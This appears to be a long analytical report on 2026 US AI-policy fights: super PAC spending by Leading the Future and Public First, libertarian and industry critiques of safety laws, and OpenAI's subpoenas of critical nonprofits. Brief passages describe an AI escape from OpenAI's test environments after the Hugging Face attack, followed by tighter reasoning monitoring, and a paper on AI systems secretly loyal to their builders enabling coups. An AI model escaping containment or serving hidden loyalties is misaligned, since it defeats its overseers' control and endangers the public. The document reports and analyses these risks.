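| FRONTIER Act | Pending; expires in January | Qualified support, with disputes over preemption | The Hugging Face attack; Democratic election wins; industry's wish for one standard |
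| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending; expires in January | MIRI's book persuaded one of its two main sponsors | Coxon's resignation; public hostility to AI companies |

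## How is money from each side used in elections?

The dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws spread to congressional elections. Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent well over $100 million on the 2026 midterms. AI investors and executives funded Leading the Future, while Public First relied on money from Anthropic, some Anthropic employees and many donors it has not named.

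### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing to help candidates of either party who favour light regulation, according to Fortune (2025). In its first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025. The group advertised $125 million, but that figure also covers affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, according to NOTUS.

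By March 2026 the main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people had given 99 percent of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 as a counterweight. It consists of a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million as of the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

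| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One national standard with light rules | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, $40 million, which may not go to elections |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
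| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners in November | 41 of 48 candidates | 10 of 17 candidates |

The spending totals and win records come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which ran when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million on the same elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

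The two Democratic arms spent almost the same amount through 1 December, according to FEC data, with $18.8 million from Think Big and $18.5 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC. But Think Big supported 16 Democrats and opposed one, while Jobs and Democracy PAC put 81 percent of its money into a single primary, according to Transformer.

### Where the donor disappears

Suppose a company gives a dollar to Public First Action and attaches no conditions.

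1. Public First Action receives the dollar. It does not have to tell the public who gave it.
2. It passes the dollar to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The super PAC must report where its money came from, so it lists "Public First Action".
3. Jobs and Democracy PAC pays a firm to make and broadcast an advertisement, and reports the payment and the candidate it was meant to help.

A voter who sees the advertisement can look up the super PAC and find the nonprofit that funded it, but can't trace the money from there to the company. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million, about three quarters of it ($15.4 million) through Public First Action.

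Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its $20 million gifts, made in February and July, may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Early in the year, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* inferred that if Anthropic's money could not go to the super PACs, the first $5.5 million that Public First Action sent them must have come from other donors. Public First Action would not name those donors. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, so this criticism came from a friendly publication.

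The restriction on Anthropic's gifts may matter less than it seems. A nonprofit that planned to spend $10 million of its own money on public education can use a restricted gift for that instead and move its own $10 million to elections. Whether Anthropic's gifts had this effect depends on what Public First Action would have spent on education without them, which outsiders can't know. The group did have other money, since Anthropic had provided about a quarter of the $80 million raised by June.

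Leading the Future's money is easier to trace at this stage. A dollar from Andreessen goes to the main super PAC, then to Think Big, which spends it on advertising, and FEC filings name him as the donor. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors, but it is not the network's main tool for influencing elections.

Leading the Future's network is accused of hiding who it pays. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that the network's Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center (2026) calls them shell companies that hide the final recipients. Even if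 the allegation is true, this is a less serious problem for voters than hidden donors, because knowing who wants a candidate to lose is more useful than knowing who made the ads.

### Company money and movement money

Public First's named donors are mostly Anthropic employees. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $3.4 million in gifts to its bipartisan super PAC between April and June, about 93 percent of it from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of technical staff, gave $999,900. Shauna Kravec gave $500,000 and Jan Leike $400,000. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. The super PAC passed nearly all of the quarter's money on to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

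Some of these donors have ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes Leike, who led alignment research at Anthropic until May, as highly influential in the movement. It also found that staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours had given directly to candidates' campaigns. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts worth more than $880,000. The law caps a direct gift at $3,500 per election, but the candidate can spend it on staff or rallies. A super PAC, by contrast, has to guess what the campaign needs.

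Gifts from Anthropic researchers who fear AI are hard to classify. These researchers may be acting on beliefs they held long before joining the company, but they probably also own shares in it. Gifts from people at Coefficient or 80,000 Hours are better evidence of what the movement wants, though these gifts are far smaller.

Anthropic's own $40 million is company money. Calling it effective altruist money would require evidence that the company is spending against its commercial interests, or at least without regard to them. The policies it backs are mixed evidence of this. In February Anthropic (2026) listed disclosure rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips and resistance to weak federal preemption. It already publishes safety plans, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in existential risk could have backed the same policies.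 In July it also asked for government powers to block dangerous models, which could stop one of its own releases. Anthropic denies that the policies are for its benefit. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics say the company wants rules that hinder competitors.

The figures don't support the Stanford Review, which treats all this as one effective altruist network and describes Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic. Anthropic's share is 40 percent at most when July's gift is added to the June total, and the other donors are largely unknown. Some may well be effective altruists, but nobody can count them until Public First Action names them.

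The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. OpenAI's own political money has gone to a third kind of spending, meant to shape California's rules on chatbots and child safety regardless of who holds office. It went to a committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed a ballot measure on the issue, and OpenAI countered with its own. The two agreed on a joint version in January 2026, then shelved it and turned to the state legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April. Some child-safety groups said they had been asked for endorsements without learning of OpenAI's role, and at least two withdrew.

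### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan and became Leading the Future's first big target. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, but Transformer found that it had spent only $3 million by around the start of June, less than Think Big had by then. Smaller groups brought the total on his side to about $19 million. One of them, Dream NYC, started with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee.

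Both sides ran advertisements about immigration enforcement that gave viewers little indication the dispute was about AI. Think Big's early advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of the network's donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC responded in an advertisement, quoted by NBC News, that "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids on our community" were trying to buy the seat. Both sides were presumably following their polls, since Democratic primary voters care a great deal about immigration raids and much less about incident reporting by AI developers.

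Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had been the favourite and received $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take direction from either of them, then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future defeated the candidate but ended up with the same policy. The victory also hurt the network afterwards. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against attacks like this one. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what Think Big had spent on the race. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not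 give again.

The safety side did not get much for its money either. Its candidate lost, as Carrick Flynn had in 2022 despite Sam Bankman-Fried's millions.

### Three other races

Public First had more success in North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. She narrowly survived a primary challenge from the progressive Nida Allam. The money could have mattered in a race that close, but Foushee also had the usual advantages of an incumbent.

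In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Public First ran its own, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Donalds won and came out in favor of state regulation, which Public First wanted and Leading the Future's funders oppose.

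Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that its network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks, and she lost. About half of the money came from a new committee, Building the Future. On 1 December, Transformer listed no donors for the committee because Transformer's fundraising figures ended in September. A committee that starts late can spend money before voters can see who funds it.

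Advertisements from both sides seldom mentioned AI across the country. In examples collected by ArcaMax, Public First's network promoted Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah with praise from Trump, and Leading the Future's network promoted Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to drug companies.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, has the support of union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. It spent over $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez in California. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

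### What a win or a loss can show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. These figures mostly reflect whom each group chose to back. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, which is about what a donor would expect after picking 48 candidates who each had an 85 percent chance of winning without the donor's help. Many of its candidates held safe seats, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, says its riskier picks mostly lost.

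By July, only one of Public First's candidates had lost, according to CNBC. That month it announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, and in November several of the Republicans it had backed lost in a Democratic wave. Its win rate would have been higher if it had supported only Democrats, as would almost any other group's.

Academic research has found little evidence that money decides general elections. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed roughly constant, and found that spending made very little difference. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, calls and mail, and estimated that the average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. They found larger effects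 in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis of spending by both networks. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept attributes the retreat from general elections to the public's hostility to AI and data centres. Any effect of the spending would be easiest to see in close primaries, but there were few of them. Bores's defeat doesn't show whether the money had an effect, because no one knows how he would have done if neither side had spent anything.

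The spending may also be meant to influence politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that it is partly a signal to others about who will be punished or protected for leading on AI regulation. If the signal works, fewer legislators will sponsor strict bills, an effect that won't show up in election results. The early signs are poor for Leading the Future. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat it backed with $1.13 million, called for "federal guardrails" after winning his seat. But the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future therefore needs only 41 senators to block a bill that Public First supports.

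## What do libertarian and industry critics argue, and do the arguments hold?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made several of the objections that libertarians and industry figures still make to AI safety laws in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Two years later, he helped to fund Leading the Future. Critics say such laws protect large companies from competition, do more harm than they prevent and give a few people too much control over AI. They also say a handful of rich donors manufactured the demand for these laws. These claims are independent, and most are stronger against a halt or a licensing system than against the laws that states have passed.

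### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. On a podcast reported by Fortune (2023), he said two groups wanted the ban: Baptists, who sincerely believed alcohol was ruining the country, and bootleggers, who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to approve a few large developers and keep out start-ups and free models. He wrote that the problem with the bootleggers "is that they win" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

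Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 2 percent of it on compliance. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. The same $10 million would be about 0.015 percent of that. A law can therefore help a large company compete even while costing it money, and even if everyone warning about the danger is sincere.

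David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises him, applies this argument to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is firmly on his side, quotes him from a May 2025 episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He said that fears about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate, but that Anthropic inflated them and people should worry about its agenda. In October 2025, 404 Media reported, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor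 accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Anyone can check the charge against the companies' record, because most of them have taken public positions.

| Proposal | Who would be exempt | AI companies or leaders in favour | AI companies or leaders against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for advanced AI, 2023 | Never settled | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Jack Clark of Anthropic |
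| California SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models below 10^26 calculations or $100 million in training costs | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Companies under $500 million in revenue, from the main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI sought a broad exemption |
| Light federal rules that override state laws | Not applicable | OpenAI's president, as a donor to Leading the Future | Anthropic |

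The behaviour of most large AI companies doesn't fit the claim that they want safety laws to protect them from competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though they could have afforded to comply with it. OpenAI best fit Andreessen's description in 2023, when Altman called for licensing, but it later opposed much milder rules. Anthropic is the only leading developer that has repeatedly backed safety laws, but it opposed licensing, the kind of rule most likely to keep competitors out.

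The thresholds also support Anthropic's defence. Dario Amodei replied to Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. SB 53 fits that description for most start-ups, because their revenue is far below $500 million. But a challenger just above that line pays the 2 percent in the example above. A start-up far below it can also suffer if it builds its product on a larger developer's free model and the law leads that developer to stop releasing such models.

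Sacks has a better case against pre-release testing. He says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He argues that this would be self-regulation in name only, and that the body would really be an agency that approves models before release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China will win while American models wait for approval.

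Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there faces more federal and local rules than AI companies face from Washington. He adds that regulation is not the main reason carmaking is concentrated. The restaurant comparison is weak, since opening a restaurant is cheap and an inspection is quick. Sacks's comparisons with drug and aircraft approvals, which can take years, are closer to what testing a complicated AI system might involve. A long queue for approval would also delay Anthropic's new models, but Anthropic could keep selling its old ones while a newcomer would have nothing to sell.

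A harsher version of the charge appeared in September 2026, after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman endorsed it. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* described the plan as a cartel that would freeze out smaller companies. Competitors who agree to slow down together do keep their market positions, and such agreements are rightly suspect under antitrust law. Mowshowitz replies that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that the fear is marketing. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a company that wanted favourable rules would also want to control its message.

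State laws now provide a way to test whether regulation protects incumbents. If it does, fewer new developers should grow past the size at which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply, and those that do should spend a noticeably larger share of revenue on compliance than Anthropic does. Internal documents discussing a law's effect on rivals would be stronger evidence, but nobody has produced any. The record so far supports a modest form of the charge, that Anthropic backs rules it can easily meet. It does not support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 months before Anthropic gave it any support, and Anthropic spent those months getting it weakened.

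### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, made the fullest case against precaution in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book first published in 2014. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Courts and agencies would handle problems as they appear, using existing law on fraud, discrimination or defective products. Under the opposite default, the precautionary principle, developers must show that a product is safe before they release it.

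The argument relies on a bias in how governments make mistakes. Officials may lose their jobs for approving a product that kills people, whose names are known, but when they block a product that would have saved people, nobody knows who would have lived. Thierer concludes that policy based on worst cases will prevent the best cases from happening. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

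Andreessen puts it more dramatically in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing, "We believe Artificial Intelligence can save lives — if we let it," as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He describes deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been delayed, as a form of murder. He also warns that people who dwell on the downsides of technology may miss breakthroughs as large as electricity or vaccines. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objects that he ignores or belittles evidence of the social and economic harm technologies have done.

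Nuclear power is the critics' favourite example. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative radio host Erick Erickson talks about the 100 nuclear plants that America never built after the film *The China Syndrome* and the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody directly, while the coal that power companies burned instead killed a great many people. Cari Tuna draws a different lesson, that better early rules could have prevented the overreaction. Both can be right, and if they are, a serious AI accident could lead to the excessive regulation that the critics want to avoid.

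How much delay is worth accepting depends on a sum like the ones donors do. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Delaying it by a year then costs 6 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people, the two sides balance when

reduction in risk = 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or about one in 1,300

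The delay is worth accepting if researchers would use the year to cut the risk by a whole percentage point, but not if they would learn nothing useful, even if AI is extremely dangerous. The usual argument over how likely a catastrophe is therefore leaves out how much the delay would reduce the risk. This calculation also has little bearing on a law like SB 53, since publishing a safety plan doesn't delay medical progress by a year.

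The best reply to Thierer is that his approach depends on someone being able to correct mistakes. Carmakers recall faulty brakes and courts award damages, so the next car is safer. An AI system beyond human control, or a pandemic that someone designed with AI's help, might leave nobody able to make such corrections. A society that delays the technology can still build it later, but it can't undo the loss of control over a system it has already built.

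Thierer's side can answer that waiting isn't fully reversible either. The nuclear rules lasted for decades, agencies rarely abolish themselves, and a rival country may use the time to get ahead. His principle also has an exception for serious harm, so in theory he and the safety advocates disagree only about whether the evidence of such harm is good enough yet.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence for both sides. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks afterwards, tightened the closed environments in which it tests models and began monitoring the models' reasoning more fully. This is trial and error working roughly as Thierer would hope. But OpenAI had believed those environments were secure, and a more capable system might do far worse damage on its first escape. It would help to know whether fixes for small failures still work in the next,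 stronger generation of models. If the same problems keep coming back, correcting mistakes afterwards will look much less safe.

Sacks seems less sure than he was in 2025, when he said there was no evidence for the level of alarm about AI. Freedom Bunker reproduces remarks, posted online in December 2026, in which he calls it "a recipe for Frankenstein" to train a superintelligence that thinks of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He shares this fear of losing control of AI with the people he calls doomers, but he thinks Anthropic is the most likely to cause it.

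### Effective accelerationism

Thierer wants harmful products to have legal consequences. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name parodies effective altruism, is a looser online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a chip start-up, helped launch it in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that intelligence and economic growth are part of this process.

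The inference is poor, because what people should want doesn't follow from a physical tendency. Techdirt, which is hostile to the movement, describes the choice it offers humanity as "accelerate or die" and notes that members dismiss doubters as "decels". It also criticises Andreessen, who embraced the movement, for writing that markets are "the proper determinant" of which technologies get built. Many libertarians would agree with him, though his view would give voters no say.

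Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, proposed a compromise in November 2023. He argued for speeding up technologies that mainly help defenders, such as vaccines and secure software, and being more careful with ones that help attackers. He also feared that plans to make AI safe by restricting it to a few trusted developers would give those developers too much power.

### Too powerful to centralise

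During the August argument, Sacks wrote, in a sentence Kahn quotes, that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to hand out widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize." Critics fear that licences would let officials decide who may build AI, and that monitoring of computing power would let them watch everyone who tries. They also fear that limits on open (or open-weight) models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would leave everybody else renting AI from a few approved companies.

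Monitoring computing power would involve few organisations at first, but it could extend to thousands as training becomes more efficient. A chip of the kind companies used for training in 2023 does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A model at California's threshold of 10^26 calculations would therefore occupy 30,000 such chips for about three months, and only a few buildings in the world could do that. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, an equally capable model would need only about 120 chips after five years, and many universities and medium-sized companies own that many. The regulator would then have to let the ability spread or start monitoring thousands of organisations, and a government that had called the ability catastrophic would find it hard to let it spread.

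Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who said many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer", and so are not eager to reduce industry concentration. From the right, William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute argued in Compact magazine that federal purchasing rules should favour open-weight models, so that the country never depends on intelligence that a handful of labs can withhold. The Economist's editorial in Hindustan Times, though broadly friendly to effective altruism, expresses alarm that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology.

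Some safety researchers have the same fear. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group where William MacAskill also works, argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, but a leader who replaced those people with AI systems would no longer need them. The systems might also be secretly loyal to whoever built them. The paper calls for outside audits to look for such loyalties and for several independent groups to have access to the best models. The movement's position is therefore less uniform than Hanson suggests. Anyone who accepts the paper's argument has a reason to regulate the leading companies, but also a reason not to merge them or put them under one ministry.

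Abuse by governments is already a concern. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Kahn reports, and Britain began to study how losing access to American AI would harm it. The case is good evidence that a government with control over AI will use that control. Because no licensing law existed, it is also good evidence that blocking safety laws does not take the control away.

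Amodei argues in reply to Sacks that AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He thinks open models only partly help, since their users need computers too. He says he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but he is vague about what happens when an open model is dangerous. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded, and those users can strip out the safeguards.

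Whether the criticism holds depends on the rule. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies tell the public more, which if anything weakens the companies. Licences and an international halt would create the powers that Sacks describes. The FRONTIER Act is in between, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. Safety advocates who trust that power might trust it less in the hands of an administration that is feuding with Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring a judge to approve any suspension within days.

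Experience will settle part of this dispute. If open models stay close behind the best closed ones, power will probably spread regardless of the law, and restrictions will be harder to justify. If the gap widens in a country with few rules, the market is concentrating power, rather than regulation.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks also attacks the movement's funding. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. Her map has hundreds of entries, and she traces much of their funding to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at over $1 billion and calls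 the result an "inflated ecosystem" run from the top down, with no grassroots.

The strongest form of this complaint is that donors' influence on policy is undemocratic, because voters cannot remove a donor as they can a legislator. When a few donors pay for the research, the training of officials, the journalism and the advocacy, a legislator may hear the same view from five groups and think each reached it independently. Gifts to charities are also tax-deductible, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost.

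*Follow the Power*, an article in the fiercely partisan newsletter amuse, uses Tallinn as an example. In 2025 his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first funding round. The article concedes that no document shows him directing what these groups say.

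Weiss-Blatt's account of who pays is largely right, as Coefficient Giving's own figures confirm, but Sacks draws the wrong conclusion about public opinion. He pointed out that 83 percent of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But in the same survey, only 40 percent agreed in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, according to Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, and neither country has anything like Washington's network of safety groups. Much of the $1 billion also went to technical research that few voters have heard of.

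Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' concerns. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum see the risks. Neither reply addresses the complaint about democracy, because donors may have had a large effect on which experts a senator's staff can call even if they had little effect on the public.

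Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, went further in a September 2026 essay for The Free Press. According to Free Press Journal, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans and cited Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk about saving humanity can hide self-interest. The Economist's editorial makes a related comparison with Lenin, who thought intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood the workers' interests better than the workers did.

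The comparison fits anyone who would impose a halt that voters opposed. It doesn't fit the present dispute well, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and the movement works mainly through bills, which elected legislators can reject and often do. It fits better where the movement's concerns are far from the public's, such as the weight longtermists give to people who may live in a million years, which a politician would struggle to campaign on.

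The critics have money at stake too. Andreessen's firm and Sacks's, Craft Ventures, both invest in technology start-ups, and Palantir sells AI software to the military. Charles Koch's foundations have long supported the Mercatus Center, the think tank that published Thierer's book. The industry's side is not a grassroots movement either. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, who received an offer, later helped uncover links between the nonprofit and two X accounts that posed as each other's opponents. They were called "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", and the second posted violent messages while pretending to be a safety activist.

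None of this makes Andreessen or Thierer wrong. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies no matter who points it out, and arguments from researchers on a Coefficient grant should also be judged on their merits. Andreessen doesn't do this. His 2023 essay suggests that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. The same test would disqualify most venture capitalists from praising AI. A speaker's interests matter more when a claim has to be taken on trust. Baker said in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and without a recording or a named witness there is no reason to believe Baker's claim.

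More company money is coming, which will make the question of dependence harder to answer. The technology site TNW reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. A nonprofit that hosts a fellow may find it awkward to criticise Anthropic. The clearest evidence of dependence would be that groups changed their positions after changing funders, or that funders dropped groups for disagreeing. Looking for this evidence would require full donor lists, which many organisations on both sides do not publish.

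### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI tried to get such lists through the courts. Elon Musk had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised the change. At least seven received subpoenas, according to The Verge's report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

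A sheriff's deputy served OpenAI's subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home during dinner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces its nine requests. Several were about Musk, and OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he was funding Encode. But it also demanded the name of every donor, with amounts and dates, and all documents and communications concerning SB 53, a bill Encode was then helping to pass and from which OpenAI wanted a broad exemption. Another group reportedly had to search for everything it had on SB 1047, a bill that had already failed.

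Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step for outsiders who join a lawsuit. He added that lawyers usually begin by asking for "all documents" and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

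OpenAI had some grounds for asking. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* lists the institute among Encode's publicly disclosed supporters. But this connection is weak and can't explain a demand for Encode's private messages about a California bill. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would have happily told OpenAI that Musk did not fund his group. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might suit a fight between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

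OpenAI got little from this discovery. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery, for the time being, on Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in it. Encode said it had no documents on some points and refused to hand over other documents. In October, Kwon said discovery had closed with most of his questions unanswered. By then SB 53 was law, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that same month. Musk lost the case in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). No public evidence shows that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project.

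It still hurt the nonprofits. Encode, which had three employees, avoided a large legal bill only because lawyers worked for free. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

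## What do critics on the left, in academia and inside the movement say?

Most critics on the left want more rules for AI companies, and complain that effective altruists have steered politicians towards the wrong ones. Libertarians, by contrast, worry that safety laws will hold those companies back. Academics have tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, and have studied how the movement's ideas spread. Some of the most specific complaints come from people who work on AI safety.

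### The distraction argument

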